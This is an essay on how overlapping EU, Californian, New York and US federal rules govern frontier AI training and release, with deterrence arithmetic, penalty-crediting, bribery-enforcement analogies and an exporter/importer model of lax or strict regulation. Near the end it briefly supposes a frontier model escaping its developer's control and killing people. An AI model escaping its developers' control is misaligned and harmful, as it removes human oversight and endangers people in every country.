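# Coordination failures in the transnational regulation of frontier AI: under-deterrence, over-deterrence and conflicting obligations

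## How one frontier model comes under several governments' rules

Frontier AI models, such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT series, are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Several governments now regulate how companies train and release them: the European Union through its AI Act, California through its 2025 statute SB 53, New York through its RAISE Act, and the US federal government through export controls and voluntary agreements. These laws follow no common plan, and each has its own thresholds, duties and penalties. A company that sells worldwide can fall under most of them at once.

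Rules that governments write separately can together leave dangerous conduct unpunished, burden worthwhile conduct too heavily, or impose requirements that a company cannot meet all at once. The outcome depends first on which governments have authority over each stage of a model's development and use.

A hypothetical company based in San Francisco trains a frontier model in a Texas data centre, using 3 × 10^26 operations, the elementary calculations that adjust the model's parameters. Its staff use the model internally for some months before the company offers it to customers in sixty countries.

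### Training

Lawmakers cannot test a model before it exists, so they mostly use the amount of computation in its training to estimate how powerful it will be. A compute threshold is the number of training operations above which a duty applies. The threshold is 10^25 operations for the strictest European duties and 10^26 in California and New York. The hypothetical model passes the European threshold a thirtieth of the way through its training and the American one a third of the way through.

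California's authority starts on the first day of training. SB 53, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers anyone who has trained or begun to train a model above the threshold, and it counts the operations a developer intends to use as well as those already used. The developer's head office in San Francisco gives California a clear basis for regulating it. It is less clear how far SB 53 applies to developers based elsewhere, and the law firm DLA Piper (2025) pointed out that the law has no specific wording on activity within California. New York's act, in the amended text from the New York State Senate, applies only to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

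The United States is the company's home country, and its government can exercise much of its power over training without a statute. On 3 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, White House officials met six companies that had signed a voluntary accord, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The companies promised that by the end of the month an outside auditor and an internal team would be overseeing the safety of their models. A government can reach such an agreement far more easily with companies based in its own country.

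The EU's authority over training is weaker and less clear. *Article 2* of the EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Yet a company that plans to sell in Europe must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will cross the threshold, which may be before training starts. The Commission's *General FAQ* dates the duties from the moment the model crosses the threshold, at least where a company has disputed its classification and lost. These positions are hard to reconcile, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading. The notices go to the EU AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The Commission has been able to fine the developers of these models since 2 August 2026.

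The location of the computers makes no difference for the imaginary model, because Texas and California are under the same federal government. It matters a great deal for a Chinese developer that rents computing power in Singapore, because China has authority over the company, Singapore has authority over the building, and the United States has a claim through the chips. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) described this route as a loophole in US restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. On 15 November 2026 the US Commerce Department, which runs the country's export controls, issued a rule to close it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that data centres abroad will need a licence to provide large amounts of computing power from US-controlled chips to companies with headquarters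 in China and certain other countries. Operators will need the licence even if they had no part in importing the chips. The rule was not yet in effect on 18 November, and WilmerHale doubts that Commerce has statutory authority for all of it.

Training is the stage at which the fewest governments have a say. It happens once, in a building that outsiders have no reason to enter, and a foreign regulator usually learns of it from a notice the company chose to send.

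### Internal use

After training ends, the company's engineers may use the model for months before the public sees it, to write code or help build the next model. Under SB 53, a company "deploys" a model only by making it available to a third party, so the duty to publish a report at release does not apply yet. Large developers must still send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. New York will collect similar summaries through an office in its Department of Financial Services, and the state's attorney general can sue developers that fail to file. These are the US state authorities that matter most for frontier models.

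EU rules can also apply to a model that has not been released. The European Commission counts a model as placed on the market if the company uses it in internal processes that are essential for a product or service it provides to others, or in ways that affect the rights of people in the Union. Using the model to handle complaints from French customers would therefore count, but using it only for experiments on the next model probably would not.

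An employee's nationality can matter even inside the San Francisco office. Under US export law, giving controlled technology to a foreign national on American soil can count as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. This rule may cover a Canadian or Indian employee who works directly with the model's parameters. The Commerce Department relied on the idea in a June 2026 directive to Anthropic that covered the company's foreign staff.

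Some government testing takes place before release. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), does this testing. It takes part in a voluntary federal framework for testing models, which the White House completed in August 2026 but did not publish, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Its British equivalent is the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body that tests frontier models. Neither body can fine a developer. The American centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to *Preocupa Independencia de la División de EUA que Evalúa Seguridad*, an Associated Press story carried by the Mexican broadcaster N+.

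### Release

On release day, the number of governments with authority over the model rises from a handful to dozens. Every country where the company offers the model becomes a market state, which can claim authority wherever the company and its computers are. The EU's AI Act, for example, applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. Lawyers call this extraterritorial reach, the application of a law to conduct or companies outside the country that made it. The European Commission counts almost any channel as placement, including a download, a cloud service, a finished app, or an API, the connection through which a customer's software sends requests to a model.

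The company may enter a market without meaning to. Suppose a firm in Ohio builds the model into an accounting program and sells it in France. The developer in San Francisco must still meet the EU's obligations for the model unless it has explicitly excluded distribution in the Union, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. The AI Act also covers providers of finished AI systems, such as the accounting program, who are outside the Union when people inside it use the output, even if the system isn't sold there.

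Market states have broad authority over a finished product. They can demand documents, impose fines and, as a last resort, keep the model out of their markets. They cannot inspect the Texas data centre without American cooperation, and they cannot step in early enough to prevent a problem during training. The home state's position is nearly the reverse. The June 2026 directive barred access by foreign nationals, and because Anthropic could not separate them from other users at short notice, it switched off two models for all customers worldwide, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) recounts.

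### Serving a model and publishing its weights

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them and the model's design can run the model. A company can keep the weights on its own machines and let users exchange text with the model over the internet. Or it can publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight.

A company that offers its model only as a hosted service can refuse a request, close an account, block a country, or withdraw the model when a government orders it to. It loses that control once it publishes the model's weights. Copies then spread to people it doesn't know, in countries where it does no business, and it cannot recall them even if a government orders it to.

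Under US export rules, giving someone a model's weights probably counts as releasing technology, but it is unsettled whether letting them query the model does too. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* (Fable was one of the two models that Anthropic withdrew) argues that treating access as a release is a considerable stretch, because the user never sees the weights, architecture or source code. A likely objection is that users can distill the model, meaning they ask it huge numbers of questions and train a copy on the answers. The essay responds that people can also laboriously reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the deemed-export rule does not cover finished programs. The Commerce Department's past advice supports the narrower view. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, it told companies that remote access to cloud software is not an export if the underlying technology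 is not transferred. The department ended the directive on 30 June 2026, and a bill that would give it express power over remote access has not become law.

The same regulations exempt software that is already widely available. A developer that posts its weights publicly might therefore have a better defence than one that gives them privately to a single foreign laboratory, even though only the public release is irreversible.

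In Europe both forms of release count as placing the model on the market. The usual exemptions for open-source models do not apply above the threshold for systemic risk, the AI Act's term for dangers from the most capable models. But once a model can be downloaded, other people can alter it, and in the Commission's reading they take on the duties of a provider only if they use more than a third of the original training compute. For the imaginary model that means more than 10^26 operations, and removing a model's safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that.

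### Gaps, duplication and conflicting obligations

A gap is conduct that no rule covers, or that a rule covers on paper but no regulator can detect or punish. United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* gives the old example of merchants who avoided a king's tax by docking a few miles along the coast, in someone else's territory. Similarly, a person who strips the safeguards from a downloaded model is outside the reach of the rules for providers.

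Duplication means that two or more jurisdictions impose the same or a similar duty for the same conduct. A restaurant faces this when the city and the county both inspect its refrigerators and each charges a fee. After a serious incident, the imaginary company may have to report separately to California, New York and the EU AI Office.

A developer faces conflicting obligations when one rule requires what another forbids. A shopkeeper would be in the same position if the fire inspector ordered them to keep the back door unlocked during opening hours and their security licence required it to be locked.

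Most differences between two laws are milder than a conflict, though people often use that word for all of them. Sometimes one rule is simply stricter, and following it satisfies both. California gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, while New York gives 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe one has occurred. A company that reports to both states within those 72 hours complies with both laws. In other cases, each rule is stricter in a different way, for instance when one regulator wants the report sooner and the other wants it longer. The company can still satisfy both by writing a long report quickly, though that is unpleasant.

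Two states' rules conflict only when no action complies with both. Suppose the home state forbids any foreign national to examine the model, and a market state requires its own inspectors to examine it. No amount of money or effort would let the company comply with both rules. It can still leave the market state, because the inspection rule binds only those who offer the model there, so the conflict forces it to choose between markets. If the model's weights have been published, leaving may not free the company from the rule, because copies remain in that market.

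A company can resolve a difference in strictness by itself, by paying to meet the stricter standard, but a real conflict between rules usually requires a government to give way. Lawmakers sometimes arrange this in advance. SB 53, for example, lets developers redact parts of their published documents where federal or state law requires it, though the clause does not mention foreign law.

### Under-deterrence and over-deterrence

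Gaps, duplication and conflicts describe how rules fit together, while deterrence concerns how rules affect behaviour. Under-deterrence means that the expected cost of breaking the rules is too low to induce precautions whose benefits to the world outweigh their costs. For example, if the fine for parking in a bus lane is €50 and wardens catch one car in a hundred, the expected penalty is 50 cents, which is the chance of a fine multiplied by its size. A garage costs more than that, so a driver parks in the bus lane and holds up forty bus passengers.

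Over-deterrence is the opposite error, in which expected penalties and compliance costs are high enough to stop worthwhile conduct or force wasteful precautions. For example, a village might cancel its summer fair because the permits and insurance cost more than the fair brings in. If the worst accident in twenty years was a sprained ankle, the village has probably lost the fair without preventing any serious harm.

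Gaps in regulation tend to cause under-deterrence because conduct without a penalty has an expected penalty of zero, while duplicate rules tend to cause over-deterrence because their costs and sanctions add up. However, gaps don't always lead to under-deterrence, and duplication doesn't always lead to over-deterrence.

A gap in the law does little harm if customers, courts or the home state already give the company enough reason to take care. It can even discourage lawful activity, because when nobody can tell whether a rule applies, cautious companies may stay out of a market they could lawfully enter. *When AI Rules Diverge* (2026), a law student's essay on Völkerrechtsblog, argues that the same divergence between national rules leads some companies to delay products and lets others work from permissive countries. The essay does not measure either effect, but both can occur because careful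 and careless companies respond differently to the same uncertainty.

Duplicate requirements can add little work for a company. SB 53 and the RAISE Act describe the required safety documents in almost the same words, so much of what a company writes for one state will serve for the other. Duplication can also be useful when a single regulator would catch too few violations, because a second one brings the expected penalty closer to the right level. But duplication can coexist with under-deterrence. If two offices each assume that the other is reading the reports, the company bears the cost of filing twice and still runs little risk of getting caught.

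## How penalties from several regulators combine

A fine deters a company only if the company expects breaking the rule to cost more than obeying it. In *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, Becker (1974) treated lawbreaking as an ordinary economic choice that people make when they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and money. He wanted governments to choose the amount of policing and punishment that minimizes the total loss to society, including the cost of catching and punishing people.

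*The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) derives the best fine for a single authority to set. Someone who cares only about average outcomes will do a harmful act if the gain exceeds the expected penalty, so the best fine is the harm divided by the chance of punishment. If a factory's waste does €1,000 of damage and inspectors catch one polluter in four, the fine should be €4,000. The factory will then pollute only when proper disposal would cost more than the damage. Jeremy Bentham proposed much the same formula in 1789.

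A frontier developer faces several authorities at once, and the chance and size of the penalty differ from one to the next.

### One precaution, three regulators

Take a precaution such as an extra round of safety testing. It costs an amount c, and it lowers the chance of a disaster by d. The disaster would do harm H, mostly to people outside the company. The precaution is worth its cost to the world if

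c < d × H.

The developer compares c with the fines it risks by skipping the test. Each regulator has some chance p of sanctioning it and a sanction of size S. Leaving aside lawsuits and damage to its reputation, the developer takes the precaution only if

c < p₁S₁ + p₂S₂ + p₃S₃,

with one term for each regulator that requires the test. The formula rests on two simplifications: a developer that does the test runs no risk of a fine, and regulators can punish a developer for skipping it even if no disaster follows.

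In a numerical example, the developer has annual revenue of €20 billion. The EU can fine it 3% of that, or €600 million, and two US states can fine it $1 million each. Each of the three regulators has a one-in-ten chance of sanctioning a developer that skips the precaution. Counting a dollar as a euro, the expected penalty is €60.2 million, of which €60 million comes from the EU and €0.1 million from each state. The one-in-ten chance is illustrative, because the European Commission's power to fine developers is too new for anyone to estimate the real figure.

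If the disaster would do €100 billion of harm and the precaution lowers its chance by 0.1 percentage points, the precaution is worth €100 million. If it costs €80 million, the developer ought to take it. But the developer would spend €80 million to avoid an expected penalty of only €60.2 million, so it is under-deterred and doesn't take the precaution.

If the disaster would do only €10 billion of harm, the same precaution is worth €10 million. A developer will still take it if it costs €30 million, to avoid the same expected penalty of €60.2 million. The developer is over-deterred, because it spends €20 million more than the precaution is worth.

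The penalties are identical in the two cases, so a list of fines is not enough to tell whether the rules are too strict. That depends on how much harm the models could do, and informed people's estimates differ by much more than a factor of ten. With a one-in-ten chance of punishment, the fines would have to total €1 billion to produce the right choice if the harm is €100 billion, but €100 million if it is €10 billion, so fines set at a fixed share of revenue cannot be right for both.

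Without the EU, the expected penalty is 0.2 million, so the developer will skip any precaution that costs more than that. This is the right choice for the precaution that costs 30 million and is worth 10 million, but the developer would also skip one that cost 5 million and was worth 10 million.

Fines from several regulators add up to a stronger incentive to take a precaution only if that precaution satisfies all of them. If the EU wants more testing and New York wants better protection against theft of the model, New York's fine gives the developer no reason to test more.

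Polinsky and Shavell show that an authority should stop a little short of full deterrence, because catching violators costs money. Near full deterrence, the extra violations do barely more harm than the violators gain, so society loses very little by spending less on inspectors.

### When one regulator's discovery alerts the others

Three regulators who look for violations independently will catch more of them than one would. If each has a 10% chance of finding a given violation, all three miss it 72.9% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), so at least one finds it 27.1% of the time.

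This does not raise the expected penalty if each regulator punishes only what it finds itself. The total is still 60.2 million. It would be the same if all three relied on a single source, such as a whistleblower who writes to all of them or none. The chance that any regulator finds out would fall to 10%, but the developer would then pay all three fines if caught.

The overlap starts to matter when regulators react to one another, because a regulator that announces a penalty shows the others where to look. Yamamoto's *Reassessing International Cooperation Between Securities Regulators* distinguishes regulators who pursue the same conduct at the same time from those who start after another has already punished it, which lawyers call carbon-copy prosecution. If discovery by any one regulator leads to all three fines, each regulator's chance of sanctioning the developer rises from 10% to 27.1%,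 and the expected penalty rises to 27.1% of 602 million, or about 163 million. The developer would now take the 80-million precaution that it wrongly skipped before, but it would also take one that cost 150 million and was worth only 100 million.

Nearly all of that increase comes from American regulators sharing their discoveries with the EU. A state with a maximum fine of $1 million adds only $100,000 to the expected penalty by itself. If it passes on everything it finds, the EU's chance of sanctioning the developer rises from 10% to 19%, which adds €54 million. A regulator with trivial fines and good information can therefore greatly increase the expected penalty, at least if a regulator with large fines acts on that information.

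### Regulators that wait for one another

Regulators can also react to one another by doing less. An investigation takes money and scarce technical staff, and if it makes a developer more careful, people everywhere benefit, including in countries that paid nothing. Verdier gives an example in *Transnational Enforcement Leadership and the World Police Paradox*. A gang of cybercriminals does $10 of harm to each of twenty countries, and any one of them could shut the gang down for $40. Doing so would leave the world $160 better off. No country acts, because each would spend $40 to save itself $10 and would rather free-ride on another country's investigation.

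Verdier adds that in cases like this the outcome depends mainly on the largest single effort. Two or three investigations that each lack the resources to dismantle the gang do not add up to one that succeeds. More regulators may therefore not always mean more detection. If three governments divide a fixed number of AI specialists among three agencies, each agency may have too few to understand what a developer did.

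In the running example, suppose each regulator relies on the other two and halves its effort, so that its chance of sanctioning the developer falls to 5%. The developer still has to deal with all three regulators and send them documents, but its expected penalty falls to 30.1 million. The size of the drop depends heavily on which regulators rely on the others. If instead both states stop investigating and the EU continues as before, the expected penalty falls by only 0.2 million. If the EU leaves the work to the states, only 0.2 million remains.

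The largest enforcer may go ahead anyway. Verdier argues that powerful states capture more of the benefit, already have investigators for domestic cases, and also gain from the fines and from turning their own laws into global standards. A country that lost $50 to the cybercriminals would pay the $40 by itself. Free-riding is also not a problem when all the harm falls in one country. If fraudsters in Canada telephone elderly Americans and pose as tax officials, the United States has a strong reason to pursue them alone. Verdier does not test this theory against data.

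For frontier AI, the theory suggests that the EU is the regulator least likely to wait, because its fines are by far the largest in the example. But the EU cannot inspect an American data centre without American help, so it may have some of the weakest evidence even though it has the strongest reason to investigate.

### Credit for fines already paid

A company that has settled with one government will usually ask the next one to subtract what it has paid. In the example, this would save the developer at most 2 million out of 602 million, but it matters much more when several regulators can impose large fines.

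If three regulators each have a one-in-ten chance of catching a violation and fining the developer €600 million, the expected penalty is €180 million when each keeps its whole fine. If each instead subtracts what the others have collected, the developer pays €600 million in total, however many of them catch it. The expected penalty is then €60 million if all three depend on the same evidence, and about €163 million if they search separately. Crediting therefore stops the fines from adding up but keeps most of the benefit of having several regulators search.

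Whether regulators should give credit for fines paid elsewhere depends on whose harm each fine covers. If all three regulators set their fines to match the worldwide harm, the developer would pay for the same harm three times, and credit corrects this. If each counted only the harm to its own residents, the fines already add up to roughly the right total, and credit would make it too low. A fine set as a percentage of revenue doesn't show whose harm the regulator counted.

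Some legal systems go further and forbid a second punishment for the same conduct, a principle called double jeopardy in the United States and *ne bis in idem* in Europe. Yamamoto describes European law as more willing than American law to recognise foreign punishments. In the United States, a foreign penalty does not block an American one because each sovereign may punish breaches of its own law, although American authorities sometimes choose to hold back. Some countries treat certain foreign administrative penalties as equivalent to criminal ones, which could matter for AI laws that rely on administrative fines.

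A ban on second punishments is much cruder than a credit because it cancels the second penalty however small the first was. A developer that had paid a US state $1 million would still owe the EU €599 million under a system of credits, but nothing more under a ban. A developer that had skipped an expensive precaution could therefore escape the €600 million penalty by quickly confessing to the regulator with the lowest penalty. Yamamoto lists such forum shopping among the arguments against an international ban, and also describes cases in which double-jeopardy concerns restrained regulators with a strong interest in acting. The arguments in favour are that a ban prevents excessive penalties and gives companies more reason to come forward, because one settlement ends the matter.

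### Harm larger than the company can pay for

No regulator can collect more than a company has. Polinsky and Shavell show that when the ideal fine exceeds the offender's wealth, the best available fine equals that wealth but still deters too little.

How soon a developer reaches this limit depends on the chance of punishment. For the precaution worth €100 million, a one-in-ten chance requires total fines of €1 billion, which a company with €20 billion in revenue could probably pay. A one-in-a-thousand chance requires €100 billion, which it could not. Once a company has reached its limit, another regulator could still help by making detection more likely, but its fine would add no deterrence because the company would have no money left to pay it. The Brazilian construction company Odebrecht reached its limit in a bribery case. According to ACC Docket, a magazine for company lawyers, the authorities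 cut its settlement from $4.5 billion to $2.6 billion because it could not pay the full amount.

Compensation after a disaster reaches the same limit sooner. A developer with assets of €30 billion that causes €100 billion of harm loses at most €30 billion. Even if it were certain to be sued and to lose, reducing the risk by 0.1 percentage points would be worth €30 million to the developer, compared with €100 million to the world. A fine for skipping a precaution can be much smaller than the harm, and the regulator can impose it while the company is still solvent.

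Fines based on revenue may also be too small to deter smaller developers. In the example, a company with revenue of €1 billion would face an expected penalty of only €3.2 million, yet its model might be as dangerous as a larger rival's. Polinsky and Shavell consider adding a prison term to the fine when an individual cannot pay. The closest equivalent for a company is probably an order to stop offering the model.

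### Vague standards

So far, this section has assumed that the developer knows exactly which precaution the regulators want. Safety rules often require something vaguer, such as "reasonable" care, and a company may learn what that means only when a regulator or court rules on its conduct.

Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, showed that uncertainty about the legal standard can lead companies to take too little care or too much. A careless company might escape liability, which weakens its reason to take care. But extra care also reduces the chance that a court will find against the company, which can push it to do more than is worthwhile.

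In their model, x is the riskiness of the company's conduct, L(x) is the harm that other people can expect from it, and F(x) is the chance that a court will find the company liable. A liable company pays for all of the expected harm. If the company is already at the level of risk that is best for society, its gain from taking slightly more risk is

(1 − F) × L′ − F′ × L,

where L′ and F′ are the rates at which the harm and the chance of liability rise with x. The term (1 − F) × L′ is the extra harm that the company expects to get away with. The term F′ × L is what it loses because liability has become more likely. If the first is larger, the company takes too much risk, and if the second is larger, it takes too little.

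The usual advice is to set a fine equal to the harm divided by the chance of punishment. Calfee and Craswell found that this advice holds if a liable company pays only for the harm beyond what the standard allows. If the company pays for all the harm, the fine should be smaller than the formula suggests, and sometimes smaller than the harm itself. If the fine is a fixed sum, its deterrent effect depends on how much a little more care changes the chance of paying it.

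A fixed fine is the easiest case to apply to AI. Suppose the EU would fine a developer €600 million for failing to do "adequate" testing. The chance of a fine is 10% with a basic testing programme and 4% with a larger one. The larger programme cuts the expected fine by 6% of €600 million, or €36 million, so the developer will spend up to that amount on the additional tests even if they do only €5 million worth of good. Now suppose the regulator is so unpredictable that the larger programme lowers the chance of a fine only to 9.9%. The expected fine then falls by €0.6 million, and the developer won't spend more than that on the additional tests even if they are worth €50 million to the world.

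Having several regulators can strengthen either effect. If the same additional tests would also reassure two other regulators that can impose large fines, the savings in expected fines add up and the developer spends even more on testing. If the regulators interpret "adequate" in incompatible ways, tests that satisfy one may not reassure the others.

Legal uncertainty can also cost companies money directly. *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (Baker and Raskolnikov, 2017) found that when enforcement focuses on larger violations, uncertainty harms even firms that are indifferent to risk.

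### Markets that are not worth entering

Just to sell in a country, a developer may need local lawyers, translated documents and staff to answer the regulator's questions, largely regardless of which precautions the regulator requires. These cost about the same in a country of five million people as in one of five hundred million. If a small country would bring in €5 million a year in profit and compliance would cost €8 million, the developer will stay away. The country's residents then go without the model, even though their government may not have wanted to keep it out.

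Fines on worldwide revenue make small markets even less attractive. Suppose this country copied the EU's 3% fine and compliance cost nothing. A careful developer would still run some risk of a harsh or mistaken ruling. If the chance of such a ruling were 1%, the expected fine would be €6 million, more than the developer's profit from the market. The same expected fine would be a minor expense in a market that brought in billions.

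A developer that leaves a market no longer faces that market's fines. If the developer in the example withdrew from the EU, its expected penalty for skipping the precaution would drop from 60.2 million to 0.2 million. Europeans would no longer have the product, but a dangerous mistake during training or internal use could still hurt them. The EU's rules would then have caused both over-deterrence in the European market and under-deterrence in the American laboratory. Withdrawal is unlikely for a company with large European sales, but more likely for one with few customers there.

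In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) asked when a regulator can drive away every non-compliant provider without losing any compliant ones. In their model, a provider pays a fixed fee to enter the market and receives a licence whose value depends on its test results. They proved that the regulator can do this only if any random mixture of failing systems also counts as failing, and a technical condition about borderline cases is met.

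A checklist of several tests easily breaks this condition. Suppose a provider must score above 60 on each of two tests. One of its systems scores 50 and 90, and another scores 90 and 50, so both fail. If the provider sends each question to one of the two systems at random, it averages 70 on both tests and passes without improving either system. Stricter rules that excluded such mixtures would also exclude an honest provider whose single system scores 70 on both. Singh and colleagues considered one regulator, but the same arithmetic would apply to two governments with one test each if a developer paid a single fixed cost and made a single decision about entering both markets.

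### What foreign-bribery cases show

Governments have long experience of punishing the same company for bribing foreign officials, and many have joined the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention, a treaty from the late 1990s. In *Between Impunity and Imperialism*, Davis (2019) describes a dominant school of thought in this field, whose supporters want the stiffest possible sanctions and as many agencies as possible involved. In *How Should Responsibility for Regulation Be Allocated?*, Davis accepts that this approach has advantages for effectiveness and legitimacy, but warns that it can also lead to conflict, duplicated work and collective action problems.

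ACC Docket counted about 11 very large settlements since 2016, a five-fold increase, and nearly all of them resulted from investigations in more than one country.

In one of the largest settlements with several regulators, the aircraft maker Airbus agreed on 31 January 2020 to pay €3,598 million to French, British and American authorities (Airbus, 2020). France's financial prosecutor received €2,083 million (about 58%), Britain's Serious Fraud Office €984 million (27%), and the US Justice and State Departments €526 million and €9 million (together 15%). The parts add up to slightly more than the total, probably because the Justice Department gave credit for half of the State Department's penalty.

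The authorities tried to avoid punishing Airbus twice. Perez reports in *The Airbus Triple Resolution* that the investigators, who worked partly as a joint team, agreed to credit fines paid elsewhere and to use a single monitor. France's anti-corruption agency was to audit the company's compliance programme for three years. Neither Britain nor the US Justice Department appointed its own monitor, though the State Department required a separate officer for export controls. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Airbus Agrees to Pay over $3.9 Billion in Global Penalties* (2020), the United States credited part of the French payment and took account of France's and Britain's stronger interest in the bribery case.

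Much of the total was for separate conduct, so it was not double punishment. The British case concerned bribes in Malaysia, Sri Lanka, Taiwan, Indonesia and Ghana, while the American bribery charge centred on China, which the French case also covered. Cleary Gottlieb's *Airbus Enters into a Coordinated Resolution of Foreign Bribery Investigation* (2020) explains that the French and British prosecutors pursued only a representative sample of markets.

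The Airbus settlement therefore shows that several governments can divide up a case and keep the total penalty under control. Perez thinks others could repeat this if the company cooperates, the legal systems are compatible and the investigators are committed. The settlement doesn't show that the total was right. It came to between 5% and 6% of Airbus's annual sales, which Perez calls large but manageable. The bribery had gone on from at least 2008 to 2015, so the prospect of penalties had not been enough to stop it. If managers had foreseen the exact fine but thought they had a one in ten chance of paying it, they would have expected to lose about €360 million, and the bribes could have earned Airbus more than that if they won enough aircraft orders.

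The main obstacle to testing any of these theories is that nobody knows what chance they had in mind. *Multijurisdictional Enforcement Games* (Davis, 2018) treats bribery enforcement as a game played over time by companies and several agencies. The agencies change their approach in response to earlier misconduct, whereas in most economic models they announce a policy and stick to it. Researchers could in principle check the game's predictions, but, as Davis points out, outsiders usually see a bribe or an investigation only if it ends in a formal sanction. A year with few cases could therefore mean that companies have stopped paying bribes or that agencies have stopped finding them.

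The data are better on the size of sanctions. In *Foreign Affairs and Enforcement of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act*, Choi and Davis (2014) examined US bribery cases resolved between 2004 and 2011 and found that worse and more extensive bribery drew larger sanctions. This is encouraging because penalties should rise with harm. But the data leave out undiscovered bribes, so the study cannot show how likely a company was to be caught.

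A company's nationality may also affect how likely it is to be penalized and how large the penalty is. Davis (2023), in *International Regulation of Law Enforcement*, describes the case of SNC-Lavalin, a Canadian engineering company that had paid bribes in Libya for more than a decade. Canada's prime minister, Justin Trudeau, pressed the attorney general to negotiate a settlement that would spare the company a criminal conviction, because he feared that a ban on government contracts would cost thousands of jobs. Canadian law, following the OECD convention, prohibited considering the national economic interest in that decision, and the resulting scandal nearly brought down the government. Davis argues that states put such rules in treaties because they expect one another to treat companies leniently when the harm falls abroad, to treat foreign competitors more harshly, and to hide what they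 are doing.

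## Why governments set rules too weak or too strict for the world

A government that shields its own company from prosecution because the victims live abroad can also write its laws to protect that company for the same reason. *The Case for International Antitrust* (Guzman, 2004) explains how this affects antitrust law, the rules against cartels and monopolies. Much of its reasoning also applies to any product made in some countries and used mostly in others.

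### Exporters and importers

Suppose a country's companies make x% of the world's output of some product and its residents buy y% of it. Guzman assumes, for simplicity, that monopoly profits and harm to consumers are split in the same proportions. A government that cares only about its own people will then count x% of what producers gain from a lax rule and y% of what consumers lose. If the country makes 60% of the world's aircraft engines and buys 10% of them, its government will tolerate a good deal of price-fixing. If it makes 10% and buys 60%, its government will be strict, and may forbid even a merger whose savings outweigh the harm from higher prices. In a country that doesn't trade, the government weighs all the profits against all the harm.

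Guzman's argument applies equally to officials who care only about votes and campaign donations rather than the national interest, as long as most of their voters and donors are local.

Export cartels are the clearest evidence. Almost every country lets its companies fix prices if only foreigners pay them (Martyniszyn 2021, *Competitive Harm Crossing Borders*). Canada, the world's largest producer of potash, a fertiliser ingredient, sells more than 95% of it abroad through a legal cartel. Canadian buyers pay inflated prices too, but the country gains overall. Guzman's own evidence is weaker. He points out that small trading nations rarely have significant antitrust laws, and that European policy became much stricter once it moved from national governments to the EU. But small countries also have fewer officials to run an antitrust agency, which could explain why they rarely have such laws.

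Suppose one country develops AI models and another only uses them. The numbers below are the expected gains and losses from releasing two models, in billions of euros.

| | Exporter | Importer | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 8 − 3 = 5 | 2 − 9 = −7 | 10 − 12 = −2 |
| Second model | 11 − 3 = 8 | 3 − 9 = −6 | 14 − 12 = 2 |

The exporter gains from both models, so if it alone decides, it permits both releases, and the world loses 2 from the first. The importer loses from both, so if it can stop a release everywhere, it blocks both, and the world misses out on a gain of 2 from the second. Either government would therefore make one mistake, because neither has any reason to treat the two models differently.

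In principle they could bargain. The importer would pay up to 7 to stop the first model, and the exporter would accept anything above 5, so a payment of 6 leaves each of them better off by 1. The exporter could likewise pay 7 for permission to release the second model. Guzman thinks such deals are possible only within a wider negotiation, such as one that also covers trade or the environment, because talks about antitrust alone give the winners nothing to offer the losers. Bargaining over AI would be harder still, because nobody knows the real numbers and each government would have a reason to exaggerate its own.

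### When the strictest rule prevails

The importer can prevent a harmful release only if its laws reach foreign companies. If no country's laws did, Guzman would expect antitrust rules everywhere to be too lax. Even an importer would gain little from a strict law, because the law would bind only its own companies, and some of their customers live abroad.

The United States and the EU apply their antitrust laws to foreign conduct that affects their markets, so a company active in both has to satisfy both. Guzman gives the example of two countries that disagree about which agreements do the most damage. Country A is strict about agreements between competitors and relaxed about those between manufacturers and retailers, while Country B is the reverse. A company in both markets must follow A's rules on the first kind of agreement and B's rules on the second, and the combination is stricter than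 either government thinks wise.

Identical laws would not fully solve this, because two authorities can apply the same test to the same merger and disagree. If each wrongly blocks one harmless merger in ten, and their mistakes are independent, between them they will block 19% of harmless mergers.

Countries that don't regulate foreign companies still get some of this protection when others do. If the EU or the United States blocks a merger of two aircraft makers, airlines in Africa and South America also avoid the higher prices. But the protection disappears when a company can treat each market differently, for example by charging fair prices where the law is strict and overcharging elsewhere. Guzman therefore expects the same industry to face too much regulation in some countries and too little in others. An AI developer could similarly run a safe version of its service in Europe and an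 unsafe one elsewhere.

### A catastrophe that also strikes the exporter

Price-fixing by an export cartel mostly hurts foreigners, but a frontier model that helped someone make a pathogen, or that escaped its developer's control, could also kill people in the country that built it. The exporter therefore has a much stronger reason to be careful than Canada has with potash. If the risk of catastrophe raised the first model's expected harm to the exporter from 3 to 9, the exporter would forbid the release on its own, because the benefit is only 8.

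However, the exporter would still count only its own share of the damage. The United States had about 24% of world economic output in 2021, according to World Bank figures that Verdier cites, and it has about 4% of the world's people. The precaution in the earlier example costs a developer €80 million and is worth €100 million to the world. If the damage from a catastrophe were spread in proportion to output, the precaution would be worth €24 million to the United States, so a government that counted only domestic damage would not require it.

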